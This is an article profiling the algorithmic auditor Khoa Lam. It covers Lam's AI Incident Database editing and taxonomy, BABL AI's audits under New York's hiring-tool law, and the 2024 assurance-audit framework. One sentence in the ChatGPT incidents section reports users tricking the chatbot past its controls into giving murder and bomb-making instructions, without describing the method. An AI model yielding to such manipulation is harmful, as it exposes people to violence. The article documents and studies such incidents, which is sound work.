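# Khoa Lam, algorithmic auditor and researcher at BABL AI

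## Education and work on the AI Incident Database, to 2023

Khoa Lam is a co-founder of BABL AI, a firm in Iowa City that audits algorithmic systems, and the first-named author of a 2024 paper on how to run such audits. An algorithm auditor examines a system that scores, sorts or makes decisions about people, such as software that ranks job applicants, and reports whether it meets requirements, which may come from a law, a technical standard or a company's own policy. The auditor may test the system's outputs, read its documentation and question the staff who run it.

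Lam does external audits, in which an outside party examines an organisation's system. The findings tend to carry more weight with regulators and customers than those of an internal audit, which the organisation's own employees carry out. Internal auditors can usually see code, data and records that no outsider would get, but they are judging their own employer. External auditors still depend on the organisation for access and often for their fee.

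### From chemistry to responsible AI

Lam studied chemistry and music composition at Ohio Wesleyan University. On the university's page about *Pedals*, a 2014 piece Lam composed as a student project, Lam described it as a first experiment with minimalism, inspired by a solo piano work by David Lang. Pedal points, notes sustained while the harmony changes, link the three movements: C in the first, E in the second, and a trill on C and D in the third.

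*Khoa Lam*, a profile on The Org, a site that aggregates professional profiles, lists a master's degree in environmental chemistry from SUNY ESF, the environmental science and forestry college in New York's state university system. It also lists a job as a technology strategy researcher at Uncharted Power, where Lam worked on data governance and ethical practices. The profile gives no dates for either, and an aggregator is weaker evidence than a university's or an employer's own page.

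In May 2023, BABL AI's podcast, Lunchtime BABLing, released the episode *Interview with Khoa Lam on AI Auditing*. Its first listed topic was how Lam got into responsible AI, a loose name for work on making AI systems fair, safe and accountable. *Editor's Story* (2023), by Atherton, Lam and colleagues, came out the same month and includes Lam's account of one part of that path. About two years earlier, Lam had come across the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms involving AI, and thought it was a great tool for learning how algorithmic systems fail.

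With Nga Than, then a doctoral candidate in sociology at the City University of New York, Lam also wrote *AI Startups and the Hunt for Tech Talent in Vietnam* for The Gradient, a volunteer-run website about AI. The article's citation line dates it to 2022, but BABL AI did not announce it until 3 December 2023, in Werner's *BABL AI's Chief Product Officer Contributes to Article on AI in Vietnam*.

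Than and Lam argue that investment in Vietnam's start-ups grew faster than the supply of engineers. Investment rose from $272.2 million in the last quarter of 2018 to $2 billion in the last quarter of 2021, while the network company Cisco had projected a shortage of more than 500,000 technology workers by 2020. Universities began introducing data science and AI programmes only around 2019. Start-ups also compete with outsourcing firms, which pay well by local standards and employed 43.8% of the country's engineers in 2020. The head of VAIS, a speech-technology start-up, told Than and Lam that perhaps two of ten candidates from a recruiter would have the right skills.

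Than and Lam propose coding bootcamps as part of their remedy, working alongside universities and with more support from industry and government. They offer less evidence for this proposal than for the shortage. They cite two bootcamps that raised $2.6 million and $3.3 million, which is evidence of investor interest, but they have no figures on where the graduates found work. They acknowledge that Vietnamese employers strongly prefer formal degrees, and that a manager who praised one self-taught engineer called the case extremely rare.

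### Editing the database

The AI Incident Database opened to the public in November 2020, and a non-profit called the Responsible AI Collaborative now runs it. Lam, a self-described "data vis nerd", first worked with it as an outsider, building an interactive timeline of the incidents to get to know them. When the database later needed an editor, Lam applied, and joined the staff in May 2022, a few months after starting at BABL AI.

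*RAIC Holds First All-Hands Meeting* (Schwartz, 2022) lists eight full-time and part-time RAIC staff in California, Rhode Island, Uruguay and Vietnam, including Lam as database editor.

Lam's first large job was to give the incidents titles. The database had grouped individual reports, mostly news stories, by event, but readers had to work out what had happened from the headlines. According to Schwartz (2022) in *User Story Spotlights*, Lam went through every incident record and added a title, a description and the parties that had allegedly developed, deployed or been harmed by the system. For example, three news stories about a fatal crash in Utah came together under one title naming the car, the Autopilot software and the motorcyclist's death. César Varela, a staff engineer, then used the new fields to build pages that gather all the incidents connected with a given company, which made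 it easy to look up a company's history.

The AI Incident Database blog lists nine roundups of new incidents by Lam and Janet Schwartz, dated between October 2022 and July 2023. By May 2023 Lam's title was senior editor. The last post with Lam's byline is from 18 July 2023, but it is not known when the job ended.

An editor at the database decides whether a submitted report describes an incident, whether the event is already on file, when the harm began, and who built, used and was harmed by the system. In a post by Atherton and colleagues, four editors described the hardest part of this work. Three named detective work, such as establishing a chronology or finding the root cause behind a partial story. Lam named deciding whether something is an incident at all. Editors had a written guide for this, but events "in the wild", Lam wrote, "occasionally resist fitting into our neatly defined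 box". Lam called such cases humbling because they are a reminder that people shape incidents just as they shape AI systems, and bring their own values and biases to both. If so, the number of incidents in the database depends partly on who edits it.

Lam chose incident 518 as an example of an interesting case. In April 2017 a camera in a New York pharmacy filmed a man apparently stealing beer. The image was pixelated and partly obscured, and the police department's facial recognition system returned no useful matches. A detective thought the suspect looked like the actor Woody Harrelson and ran the search again with Harrelson's face. The good-quality photographs produced several possible matches and led to one arrest, according to the Associated Press story *NYPD Used Woody Harrelson Photo To Find Lookalike Beer Thief* on CBS News.

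Lam concluded that such high-stakes uses of AI urgently need better governance, monitoring and accountability. Lam's more original point was that the usual remedies for automation bias (trusting a machine's output too readily) and confirmation bias (favouring evidence for what one already believes) do not allow for users who know a tool's limits and work around them. The detective got a sound result from the software, that it could not help, but did not accept it. An auditor would not have found this problem by testing the software on ordinary photographs.

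Lam wrote that the search led to the false accusation of an innocent person. However, the AI Incident Database's public record, *Incident 518*, which lists Lam and Daniel Atherton as its editors, mentions only the arrest of "an unknown victim". The lesson about users holds either way, because searching with the wrong man's face is bad practice even if it leads to the culprit.

### Incidents, issues and variants

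While Lam was working through the records, the review queue was filling with submissions that did not meet the criteria for an incident but that the editors thought were informative about where AI might do harm. The database had only one category, so the editors could only accept or reject a report. In *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) proposed a solution. Sean McGregor founded the database, and Kevin Paeth was then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. By that time the database held more than 300 incidents, documented by more than 2,000 reports.

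They defined three kinds of entry:

- An incident is "an alleged harm or near harm event where an AI system is implicated".
- An issue is a harm that someone attributes to an AI system but that "has yet to occur or be detected".
- A variant is an incident with the same causes and the same AI system as a known incident, and with similar harms.

The word "alleged" means that editors need not establish the facts as a court would. Because the second definition includes "or be detected", a report still counts as an issue if the system may already have hurt someone without anybody noticing.

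The split between incident and issue follows computer security, where the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures system distinguishes a known weakness in software from an event in which private data was exposed. An engineer who learns of the weakness should fix it without waiting for the event. McGregor and colleagues wanted AI issues to give the same kind of warning. In American aviation, accidents must always be reported to the authorities, while reporting of lesser incidents is mostly voluntary, and they expected governments to draw similar lines for AI. They predicted that if a government fined companies for hiding AI incidents, a lower tier would let a company disclose first and argue about the classification later, perhaps in return for a waiver of penalties. They did not test this prediction about incentives.

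Their main example was facial recognition at Palestinian checkpoints. The database had received at least nine reports about systems Israeli security forces had deployed there. None documented the software mistaking one Palestinian for another, so the editors had left them out of the incident collection.

McGregor and colleagues considered the argument that this was too strict, because the system's mere existence affects people's rights to privacy and non-discrimination. They noted that a harm counts as an incident only if it would not have happened without the AI system. Palestinians might well say that human guards would still impose harms if the cameras were removed, and on that view the candidate fails the test. Editors can use the issue category to keep the nine reports without first settling the argument.

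Suppose a documented misidentification then comes to light. Editors open a new incident and attach the accumulated reports to it. Any later misidentification is a separate event with a separate victim, but researching, titling and classifying each one would soon take up all the editors' time. Editors instead record them as variants of the first incident, since they involve the same system, the same technical failings and the same harmed population. The authors also intended variants for text and image generators, which can produce thousands of similar failures that newspapers will never report.

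Variants created a small citation problem. Each incident had a permanent web address with a single number, which could not identify one event among hundreds of repeats. The proposed identifier, NAMESPACE:INCIDENT#.VARIANT#, gives the body that issues the number, then the incident, then the variant. If the first checkpoint misidentification were incident 900 (an invented number), it would be AIID:900, and a later one might be AIID:900.4. Old citations would still work, because a number without a variant refers to the incident as first reported. In 2022 the only namespace was the database's own, but the authors expected countries to set up their own databases and wanted to avoid duplicate identifiers.

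Within months, Lam applied the new vocabulary in *ChatGPT Incidents and Issues* (Lam, 2023), sorting the incidents that arrived after OpenAI released its chatbot. They included cheating in exams, amateur malware and the poorly paid, distressing work of data labellers in Kenya. Lam noted that issues could be searched separately. In one entry, users had tricked ChatGPT into giving instructions for murder and bomb-making, but nobody knew whether anyone had followed them. Lam treated this as an incident on the ground that the bypassed controls had affected OpenAI's reputation. That harm is fairly slight, and another editor could reasonably have called the entry an issue.

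### How the categories have held up

Two years later, in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) reviewed a collection of more than 750 incidents to see what editors still found difficult. Paeth and McGregor were among the five authors, so the review was not independent, though it was candid. The team identified cases that strained the editing method and grouped them by theme. They did not count how often each difficulty arose, so the study can show that ambiguity remained but not whether it had decreased.

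Much uncertainty remained. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, a discriminatory algorithm helped the authorities wrongly accuse families of fraud. It is unclear when the algorithm entered the process and, because some children went into foster care, when the harm ended. It is also unclear whether this was one incident or one for every family. Reports of car crashes often lack the technical details that would distinguish one failure from another. This is a particular problem for variants, because an editor has to know what caused two crashes before filing one as a variant of the other.

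Incident 348, an entry that the study credits to Lam, shows the difficulty of separating incidents from issues. YouTube's recommendation system allegedly showed more content about election fraud to users who already doubted the election result, but it is hard to identify a person whom this injured. The database counts such harm to society as an incident, which is a value judgment that the definition alone does not require. The requirement that the harm would not have happened without AI is also difficult to apply, because nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. Paeth and colleagues accept that the answer may be unattainable.

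The most direct evidence comes from a separate classification scheme, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology had applied to 214 of the incidents. The scheme was meant partly to distinguish harm events from near misses and issues. Its designers repeatedly rewrote the definitions and examples to help annotators agree. Disagreement fell but did not disappear, partly because annotators drew on their own cultural and personal experience. Lam had made a similar point about editors in 2023. The 2022 categories provided a place for the backlog and an easier way to file repeats, but someone still had to make the judgement that Lam found hardest.

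The database has kept all three categories and added more rules for them. The current handbook, Atherton and McGregor's *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (2026), specifies that an incident's harm falls on people, property or the environment, and extends issues to cover near harms. A variant's causes now need only be "substantially similar", whereas the 2022 definition required them to be the same. Editors may also give a repeat event its own incident if filing it as a variant would obscure distinct people, places or official responses. That exception is sensible, because harm to a person can otherwise be recorded as just a decimal under another incident's number.

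An editor now decides whether something is an incident by checking for a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a causal role for that system, a harm or credible near harm, and adequate evidence. In the worked examples, a robot that behaves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power counts as a near harm, but one that detects the fault and shuts itself down usually does not, because the safeguard worked. An incorrect chatbot answer that nobody relies on is usually classed as an issue or a product error, which would make the jailbreaking entry in Lam's ChatGPT post harder to justify as an incident today.

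Some plans have moved slowly. Paeth and colleagues intended to align "issues" with "hazards", the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's term, which they expected to prevail, but the 2026 guide still uses "issue" for the category. Its templates also refer to incidents by number, without a namespace.

In the new guide, Atherton and McGregor count interference with civil liberties as a harm, and they treat a concern about government use of algorithms as an incident once an identifiable group is subject to a consequential classification or decision. An editor today could plausibly open an incident for the checkpoint reports on that basis without waiting for a documented misidentification, but would still have to decide how much of the harm would remain if the guards worked without the software.

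## Auditor and co-founder at BABL AI, 2022 to the present

Lam edited the AI Incident Database while working at BABL AI. Shea Brown, an astrophysicist who teaches at the University of Iowa, founded the firm, which says it began auditing in 2018. The firm sells audits, advice on responsible AI, and online courses for people who want to become auditors.

BABL AI's *AI Audits* lists the services the firm sells. The firm audits hiring tools under New York City's Local Law 144 and online platforms under the European Union's Digital Services Act. It also helps clients prepare for the EU AI Act and offers certification to ISO 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. The list doesn't show which of these services the firm has provided, and the audits described below were all for the New York law.

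Jeffery Recker, BABL AI's chief operating officer, and Shea Brown outline the training on the firm's podcast, *Lunchtime BABLing with Dr. Shea Brown*. A certificate programme for auditors began in May 2023, with courses on machine learning, risk and impact assessment, governance, the statistics of testing, and auditing. In February 2026 Brown announced a five-week bootcamp for about 30 people on testing AI systems directly, including red teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its faults).

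### Lam's posts at the firm

The dates of Lam's titles are not quite consistent. According to The Org, Lam has been Chief Product Officer since February 2022, but the same profile lists posts as a machine learning researcher and as senior manager for AI audit and assurance, apparently at the same firm. Lam appears as "auditor and technical expert" in the May 2023 summary of Lam's episode of Lunchtime BABLing. Werner used the title Chief Product Officer on 3 December 2023, as did BABL AI's *The BABL Way* (2023), a statement of the firm's values from the same month. Lam therefore probably joined in February 2022, and The Org seems to have attached the latest title to that date.

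The title "co-founder" came later still. It appears in a press release of 6 June 2024 by Werner (2024), *BABL AI's Co-Founder Presents at ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency*. In December 2023, only Brown had the word "founder" in a title. The firm's staff page, *About Us*, now gives "co-founder" to Lam, Recker and Jovana Davidovic as well. By the firm's own account, it had been auditing for about four years when Lam arrived, so the title probably reflects a role Lam grew into at the firm. The staff page still listed Lam as co-founder and Chief Product Officer in August 2026, the latest confirmation of the position.

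### Colleagues and earlier papers

Most of the people Lam has published with at BABL AI are philosophers. Davidovic, the chief ethics officer, and Ali Hasan, a senior advisor, both teach philosophy at the University of Iowa. Benjamin Lange, another senior advisor, works on ethics at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich. Borhane Blili-Hamelin, a senior consultant, has a doctorate in philosophy. These four wrote *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Lange and colleagues, 2024) with Lam and Brown. Blili-Hamelin also belonged to the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance at the time. Brown has a doctorate in astrophysics and has worked on a standard for algorithmic bias at the IEEE, the engineers' professional body, according to The Org's *Shea Brown*. Of the six, only Lam and Brown trained as natural scientists.

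Two papers shaped the firm's method before Lam's own. In *The Algorithm Audit* (2021), Brown, Davidovic and Hasan criticized proposals for ethical audits as either too abstract to use or confined to technical measures that ignored the people affected. In their alternative, the auditor first lists the interests of everyone the algorithm affects. The auditor then assesses ethically important features of the algorithm, such as bias and transparency, and uses a table to connect each measure to the interests it bears on. For a hiring tool, the table might link measures of bias to an applicant's interest in equal treatment, so that anyone reading a bias score can see whom it concerns.

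Hasan, Brown, Davidovic, Lange and Georgetown law professor Mitt Regan followed with *Algorithmic Bias and Risk Assessments* (2022), based on four years of client work. They distinguished a third-party audit, which an independent outsider conducts for other people's benefit, from an assessment that a company commissions for its own use. Because regulation was so unsettled, they thought commissioned assessments were then the main way to examine an AI system's effects on society. They described a broad assessment of ethical risk and a narrower statistical test for bias, and argued that each depends on the other. Someone has to work out who could be harmed, and how, before choosing which groups and outcomes to measure.

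BABL AI's hiring audits still include both kinds of assessment, but the client carries them out and the auditor checks them. To work this way, the firm needed a law to audit against, which New York City provided.

### What Local Law 144 requires

The city passed the law in 2021 and began enforcing it on 5 July 2023, after a delay to give companies time to find independent auditors. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), it was the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial products and the publication of those audits. The law covers private employers and city agencies that use automated employment decision tools in hiring or promotion.

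Such a tool takes in data and produces a simplified output (a score, a classification or a recommendation) that the employer uses to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". CV-screening programs and chatbots that do first interviews can both qualify. Under the city's rules, software meets that test if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it override conclusions reached in other ways. An employer whose recruiters treat the score as one consideration among several may therefore fall outside the law, even if the score sways them in practice.

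An audit does not settle whether the law applies. BABL AI's *Harver Platform 2025 Bias Audit* (2025), a report on another company's hiring software, expressly does not determine whether the model is an automated employment decision tool. It also does not cover the law's other requirements, such as telling candidates about the tool.

If a tool falls under the law, the employer needs a bias audit done no more than a year before the tool is used. The auditor must be independent, which the city's rules define as able to exercise objective and impartial judgement. The rules disqualify anyone who has helped to use, develop or distribute the tool, and anyone who, during the audit, works for the employer or the tool's vendor or has a financial interest in either. The company may still choose the auditor and pay the fee, as companies do with their financial auditors.

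The employer must then publish a summary of the results on its website. The summary gives the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of people assessed and, for each group, the selection or scoring rate and the impact ratio, which compares that rate with the most favoured group's. The groups are defined by sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of these, but not by disability or age, so the audit of a tool that marks down every applicant over 50 could show no disparities.

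Local Law 144 does not require a tool to pass its audit. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide for employers, quotes the city's consumer and worker protection department as saying that the results don't require any particular action. An employer could publish terrible figures and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144, but anyone suing for discrimination under other laws could use those figures as evidence. The law relies on that legal risk, and on embarrassment, to discourage employers from using tools with poor results, as a pass mark would elsewhere.

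### How BABL AI carries out an audit

The British government published BABL AI's account of its method, *Conducting third-party audits for automated employment decision tools*, as a case study. Staff first question prospective clients to find out whether they have tested their tools enough to be worth auditing. Those that have not get guidance on what to prepare, and the rest upload their evidence to an online portal.

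The auditors compare this evidence with a published list of criteria. They inspect documents and samples of the test data, watch some of the client's analysis, and interview the employees who ran the tests or oversee the risks. One criterion is that a named person or group must be accountable for managing bias and have the power to make changes. The auditors then give an opinion of "Pass", "Minor Remediations" or "Fail", and the firm writes a public report if the law requires one. The process usually takes two or three weeks once the client hands over its documents.

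The auditors do not connect to the client's software or run the main bias tests. The firm's New York audits are attestation engagements, in which the client takes the measurements and the auditor checks the client's work, rather than direct engagements, in which the auditor takes the measurements. The distinction comes from financial auditing, and Brown devoted an episode of the podcast with Recker to it in March 2023.

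BABL AI argues that this is quicker and cheaper and that public criteria remove ambiguity from the result. It also reduces the auditors' own liability, which benefits the firm more than it benefits job applicants. The drawback is that the auditors depend on the client, and the firm openly says that companies "can still lie, hide problems, or modify testing results" in ways its auditors cannot detect. Interviews and samples make that harder, but a client that supplied consistently doctored data might well avoid detection.

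The firm's preparatory help also raises a question about independence, because it includes explaining how to calculate the selection rates and impact ratios that its auditors will later review. Explaining what a law requires is harmless, and any auditor has to do some of it, but if the firm helped to design the test, its auditors would be reviewing their colleagues' work. BABL AI says that its auditors have all carried out risk and bias assessments for *other* clients, which suggests that it tries to keep the roles separate, but it does not say where preparatory help has to stop.

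The law sets no pass mark, so a "Pass" means the firm found that the client met the firm's own criteria, including the ones on governance and risk that go beyond the city's requirements. A job applicant who reads that a tool "passed" could easily think the city had approved it or that it treats every group alike.

### What the published audits disclose

RippleMatch (2023), a recruitment platform for young people starting their careers, announced one of BABL AI's early audit results before enforcement began. The audit, dated 5 January 2023, used data from more than 170,000 applications and had three parts: risk assessment, governance and disparate impact. The large sample matters because some combinations of race and sex include few applicants, and a few hiring decisions can substantially change the ratio for a small group.

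BABL AI was still using the three parts in 2026, when it audited two products of Eightfold AI, which sells hiring software. The first was a model that matches candidates to jobs. Eightfold AI's *Our bias audit results, published in full* (2026) reports that the company passed all three parts, and promises every number for every group. The law requires only a summary from the employer, so a vendor that publishes this much detail is doing more than it has to, though it is also advertising itself.

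The second product, AI Interviewer, was harder to audit. According to Eightfold AI's *AI Interviewer, audited for bias* (2026), it too passed all three parts, and the audit also covered age, which the law leaves out. However, some of the data was synthetic and did not come from real candidates. The city's rules allow test data when a tool has too little history for a meaningful analysis, if the summary explains why and how the company produced it. Synthetic answers can show whether the software scores similar responses alike, but they are a poor guide to how real applicants from different groups will fare, because those applicants may differ in accent, phrasing or comfort with being interviewed by a machine.

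BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2026), the official document for AI Interviewer, follows the form of a financial audit report. It opens with a letter in which the lead auditor separates the company's responsibilities from the auditor's, declares independence and gives the opinion. An "Emphasis of Matter" paragraph follows, which financial auditors use to point out something readers should know that does not alter the opinion. The findings on disparate impact take up about seven pages, compared with one for governance and two for risk assessment. An outsider therefore gets a fair amount of detail on outcomes by group but has to take much more on trust about how the company runs its controls.

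BABL AI does not name the auditors in the British case study, and it is unclear which of these audits Lam worked on, if any. Lam's titles make some involvement in the firm's audits very likely, but they do not show who designed the procedure or signed a given opinion.

### Lam on auditing and generative AI

Lam's fullest public discussion of the work is the podcast episode of 8 May 2023, a 56-minute conversation with Brown. They discussed the technical side of auditing and Lam's thoughts on generative AI and large language models, the systems behind chatbots. ChatGPT had been out for only about five months.

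The firm had already begun to discuss how such models complicate an audit. In March 2023 Brown and the data scientist Jiahao Chen compared black-box testing, in which the auditor sees only inputs and outputs, with white-box testing, in which the auditor can also examine the model's internals. In April Brown discussed in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. Because of it, the same model can behave differently for each user, so testing one set-up may reveal little about another. A bias audit also needs an outcome to count, such as the scores a hiring tool gives. If a chatbot writes free text, somebody must first decide how to grade it.

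In June 2024 Lam and Brown contributed their experience to *Code & Conduct*, a study of third-party AI auditing by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. In *BABL AI Champions Ethical AI with Key Role in Ada Lovelace Institute's Audit Study*, Werner (2024) reports that the study drew lessons from health care and the car industry and called for routine audits throughout a system's life, since some risks do not show up in initial testing. This schedule is more demanding than New York's single audit a year.

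Werner quotes Lam as saying that taking part would help the firm refine its audit processes, and that "we aim to ensure our AI systems perform well". The second remark is odd from an auditor, whose job is to examine other companies' systems. It reads like a stock press-release line and is weak evidence of what Lam thinks about auditing.

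## The 2024 paper on assurance audits and its reception

In January 2024 BABL AI released *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, which the company called the basis of its method for New York bias audits. Lam, Lange and Blili-Hamelin contributed equally, so the paper's positions are joint. The six authors revised it in May, and Lam presented it in June at FAccT, the Association for Computing Machinery's conference on fairness, accountability and transparency.

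Lam and colleagues started from a gap in regulation. Lawmakers in America and Europe were calling for audits of algorithms without saying how to carry them out. A few laws had rules on who could be an auditor, but very few rules covered procedure, so two firms could audit the same tool to quite different standards. Without an agreed procedure, auditors also risked liability if their assurance turned out to be false.

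The word "audit" was a problem because people used it for anything from a journalist probing a website to a company checking its own product. Lam and colleagues considered only external compliance audits. They distinguished these from risk assessments, which can end in an open-ended list of problems. They thought an audit must end in a verdict that other people can act on.

### What a criterion audit is

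Their proposed criterion audit draws on financial auditing. An independent external auditor evaluates a system against set criteria to determine whether it "meets the requirements set by a normative framework", meaning a law or a standard. Each criterion must be something an auditor can check, and the system complies only if it satisfies all of them. The auditor must have no contract with the organisation being audited or, if that organisation pays the fee, must work under strict safeguards against conflicts of interest.

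The authors set four conditions:

- The criteria are standardised and public, so that readers of the report know what the auditor was checking.
- The audit has one narrow purpose, to measure compliance with a particular law or standard or give assurance about it.
- The auditors have standardised training and accreditation, and they answer to professional standards of ethics and quality.
- The public can see the results, at least in a restricted form that protects security and trade secrets.

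Nobody could fully meet the condition on training in 2024. The authors acknowledged that auditors mostly learned on the job and that the industry had no official certification bodies. They cited three training programmes as a start, including BABL AI's own.

The two conditions on openness address what the writer Michael Power called the "regress of mistrust". If outsiders cannot see how an auditor works, they have to trust the auditor instead of the company, and soon someone wants the auditor to be audited too. Most algorithm auditors published neither their findings nor their procedures, often because of confidentiality agreements with clients.

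A criterion audit has five steps, which generalize BABL AI's New York procedure. The auditor first scopes the system, then reviews the auditee's documents and forms a preliminary opinion on each criterion. Next, the auditor verifies the evidence, for example by reading communication logs. The auditor then publishes a report with the result for each criterion, the overall outcome and a formal opinion. The auditee may see a draft beforehand, but only to point out factual errors and important omissions. Finally, the system receives a certificate recording whether it passed or failed.

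### Who should run the tests

Under the framework, the auditor can either run the tests (direct assessment) or check tests that the auditee has run (indirect verification, BABL AI's approach in New York). In the May revision, Lam and colleagues explicitly based the five steps on indirect verification, which they had not done in January.

The revision also added the argument that auditors who run the tests themselves may be unable to judge impartially how rigorous those tests were, so it is better for one party to do the testing and another to give the assurance. Yet both versions state that direct assessment may guard better against rubber-stamping.

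The argument about distance is sound, since people are poor judges of their own work, but it only supports separating the tester from the judge. A second outside firm could run the tests instead of the company with the most to gain from a good result. That would cost more, and cost is probably a large part of why the indirect approach appeals to auditors and clients.

### Criteria for the New York law

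Lam and co-authors derived fourteen criteria for Local Law 144 to show how the framework applies to a real law. Eight concern disparate impact, three governance and three risk assessment.

The disparate impact criteria require the auditee to define the tool, justify the dataset and say what counts as a favourable outcome. For example, a company could count the candidates who got an interview or those who got a job, and the two might give very different ratios. If users can change the tool's settings, the auditee must identify the settings that affect outcomes and justify the defaults. The law lets auditors leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, but the criteria still require the auditee to justify the exclusion and show the group's size and selection or scoring rate.

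Under the governance criteria, whoever is accountable for bias must have been doing that job before the audit began. In the risk assessment, the auditee must consider how bias could arise at each stage of the system's life, whom it could affect, and how likely and severe the harm would be.

Lam and colleagues added governance and risk assessment, which the law does not require, because they thought an auditor could not otherwise tell whether the impact ratios were reliable.

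They give the example of a hiring tool that spreads its candidates over several pages, where recruiters mostly contact the people on the first. An auditor who finds this in the risk assessment should tell the colleague reviewing the impact ratios, who then checks whether the measure takes it into account. To use invented numbers, suppose the tool recommends 100 of 200 men and 100 of 200 women, giving a ratio of 1.0. If the first page has 20 places and 16 go to men, then 8% of men and 2% of women reach it, and the ratio for the first page is 0.25.

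*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the law does not specify whether an audit covers the tool alone or the whole hiring decision. In the example, an auditor who looked only at the tool's recommendations could therefore miss the problem and still meet the legal requirement.

### A worked example

Suppose a tool selects 50 of 200 men and 36 of 200 women. The rates are 25% and 18%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.18 ÷ 0.25 = 0.72.

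This is below 0.8, the threshold in the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb in American employment law. A lower ratio can attract a regulator's attention, though it does not prove discrimination. Lam and colleagues' criteria require the auditee to justify any ratio below 0.8 by explaining why the group is at a disadvantage.

The criteria also call for a test of statistical significance, to see how easily chance could produce such a gap. For samples of 30 or more this is a z-test, which divides the difference in rates by its standard error:

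- Overall, the tool selected 86 of 400 people, a rate of 21.5%.
- The standard error is √(0.215 × 0.785 × (1/200 + 1/200)), or about 0.041.
- The difference in rates is 0.07, so z is 0.07 ÷ 0.041, or about 1.70.

The difference is not significant at the 5% level, because a two-sided test requires z to exceed 1.96. If the tool treated men and women alike, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 9% of the time.

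The two measures lead to different conclusions because the ratio gives the size of the gap, while the test depends heavily on the number of applicants. With the same rates and 2,000 people in each group, z would be about 5.4. With 100,000 in each group and rates of 25% and 24%, the ratio would be a comfortable 0.96, but z would be about 5.2. The criteria therefore also require the auditee to show the uncertainty around each ratio. In the original example, a 95% interval would be roughly 0.49 to 1.05, which is compatible with severe disadvantage or with none.

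This tool could still pass. No criterion sets a minimum ratio, so the result would depend on whether the auditor accepted the company's explanation.

### The limits the authors concede

Lam and co-authors acknowledged several weaknesses. The most serious is opinion shopping, in which a company looks for the auditor most likely to give a favourable opinion. They wrote that almost nothing stopped auditors from winning business by making their audits as easy as possible to pass. A firm that follows stricter independence rules than the law requires may lose clients. If so, public criteria could even help companies shop for opinions, by showing them which auditor has the weakest requirements.

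The framework also depends on the wording of the law behind it. If the law is too broad, the audit is ineffective, and if it is too narrow, the audit becomes a box-ticking exercise. Lam and colleagues think New York's law wrongly focused on disclosing bias rather than dealing with it.

Algorithm auditors also had no agreed meaning for "pass". Financial auditors have four types of opinion, each with a settled meaning for investors, but nothing similar was in wide use for algorithm audits. The authors warned that even a simple pass or fail might be hard to interpret.

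In a disclosure of interest, all six authors stated that they worked for a for-profit company that had used the framework for New York audits since 2022, and acknowledged that wider use of auditing would be good for business. They drew on that experience throughout the paper but gave no figures on how many tools had passed or failed, or how often the audits led a client to change anything. The paper is a reasoned proposal from practitioners and does not provide evidence on whether such audits help job applicants.

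### Evidence from New York

Some of it appeared at the same conference. Afterwards Lam told BABL AI's Werner that the week's biggest takeaway was the amount of interest in auditing, and that people wanted to know how auditing works and "where it can fall short". Two other FAccT papers covered the shortcomings of Local Law 144.

For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 17 auditors and other experts between July 2023 and January 2024. They sent 42 invitations, and some firms with published audits declined. They concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime. Employers could largely decide whether it applied to them, and most considered their tools exempt. Before the interviews, the researchers had found only 19 published audits, five of them from software vendors that the law did not cover.

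Some interviewees thought an auditor must never give advice, while others sold advice alongside audits. Several reported that clients or vendors were reluctant to hand over data. One client had no records of applicants' sex and assumed an even split. An auditor at another firm said that the city's guidance hardly mentioned sampling, so anyone acting in bad faith could easily pick rows that gave "stellar results".

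Lam and colleagues' criteria bear on indirect verification because they require the auditee to justify its dataset and explain how it collected or inferred demographic information. This would expose the client that assumed an even split. A client that carefully selected flattering rows would be harder to catch, unless the auditor could draw an independent sample.

Lam was one of the sources for this research. The Ada Lovelace Institute's policy study *Code & conduct* (2024) came from the same project and is presented as a complement to *Auditing Work*. It thanks Lam and Brown by name as interview participants, and Groves and colleagues had said that their interviews would also inform a policy report. The two publications therefore count as one body of evidence. Because the researchers anonymised the interviews, readers cannot tell which criticisms of the law were Lam's.

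*Code & conduct* said more bluntly that the law had "resoundingly failed" to create a robust auditing system that made hiring fairer. But it credited the law with establishing a standard test and prompting some companies to adopt wider responsible AI practices. One interviewee, from a firm that prepares clients for audits, called the law "the first pancake", meaning a first attempt that turns out badly but is necessary.

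The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted governments to set standards for auditors, give them a right to the data they need, and keep biased products off the market. It also recommended an oversight body that could check auditors' work, which would directly remedy opinion shopping. Its recommendation to separate audit preparation from auditing would be awkward for BABL AI, which gives prospective audit clients some help with preparation.

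For *Null Compliance*, 155 Cornell University students acted as job seekers in the autumn of 2023. They searched the websites of 391 employers for up to 30 minutes each. The researchers checked the results and wrote to the employers, which left them with 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about a tool. Of the 267 employers with openings in New York City, 5% had posted an audit. The sample came mostly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent other employers, such as those hiring warehouse staff.

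The title refers to a problem with interpreting these numbers. An employer with no audit on its website may be breaking the law, may have no such tool, or may have decided that its tool is exempt. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Outsiders cannot check such claims, so the researchers could count the employers that complied but could not tell how many others were violating the law.

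The published results looked suspiciously good. Only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. Auditors had told Groves and colleagues in interviews that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that line, and that some clients paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Because they come from those interviews, the remarks are not independent confirmation, but clients have a clear motive to withhold bad results. Fines under the law are at most $547,500 a year, while a published ratio of 0.7 could help someone bring a much more expensive discrimination case.

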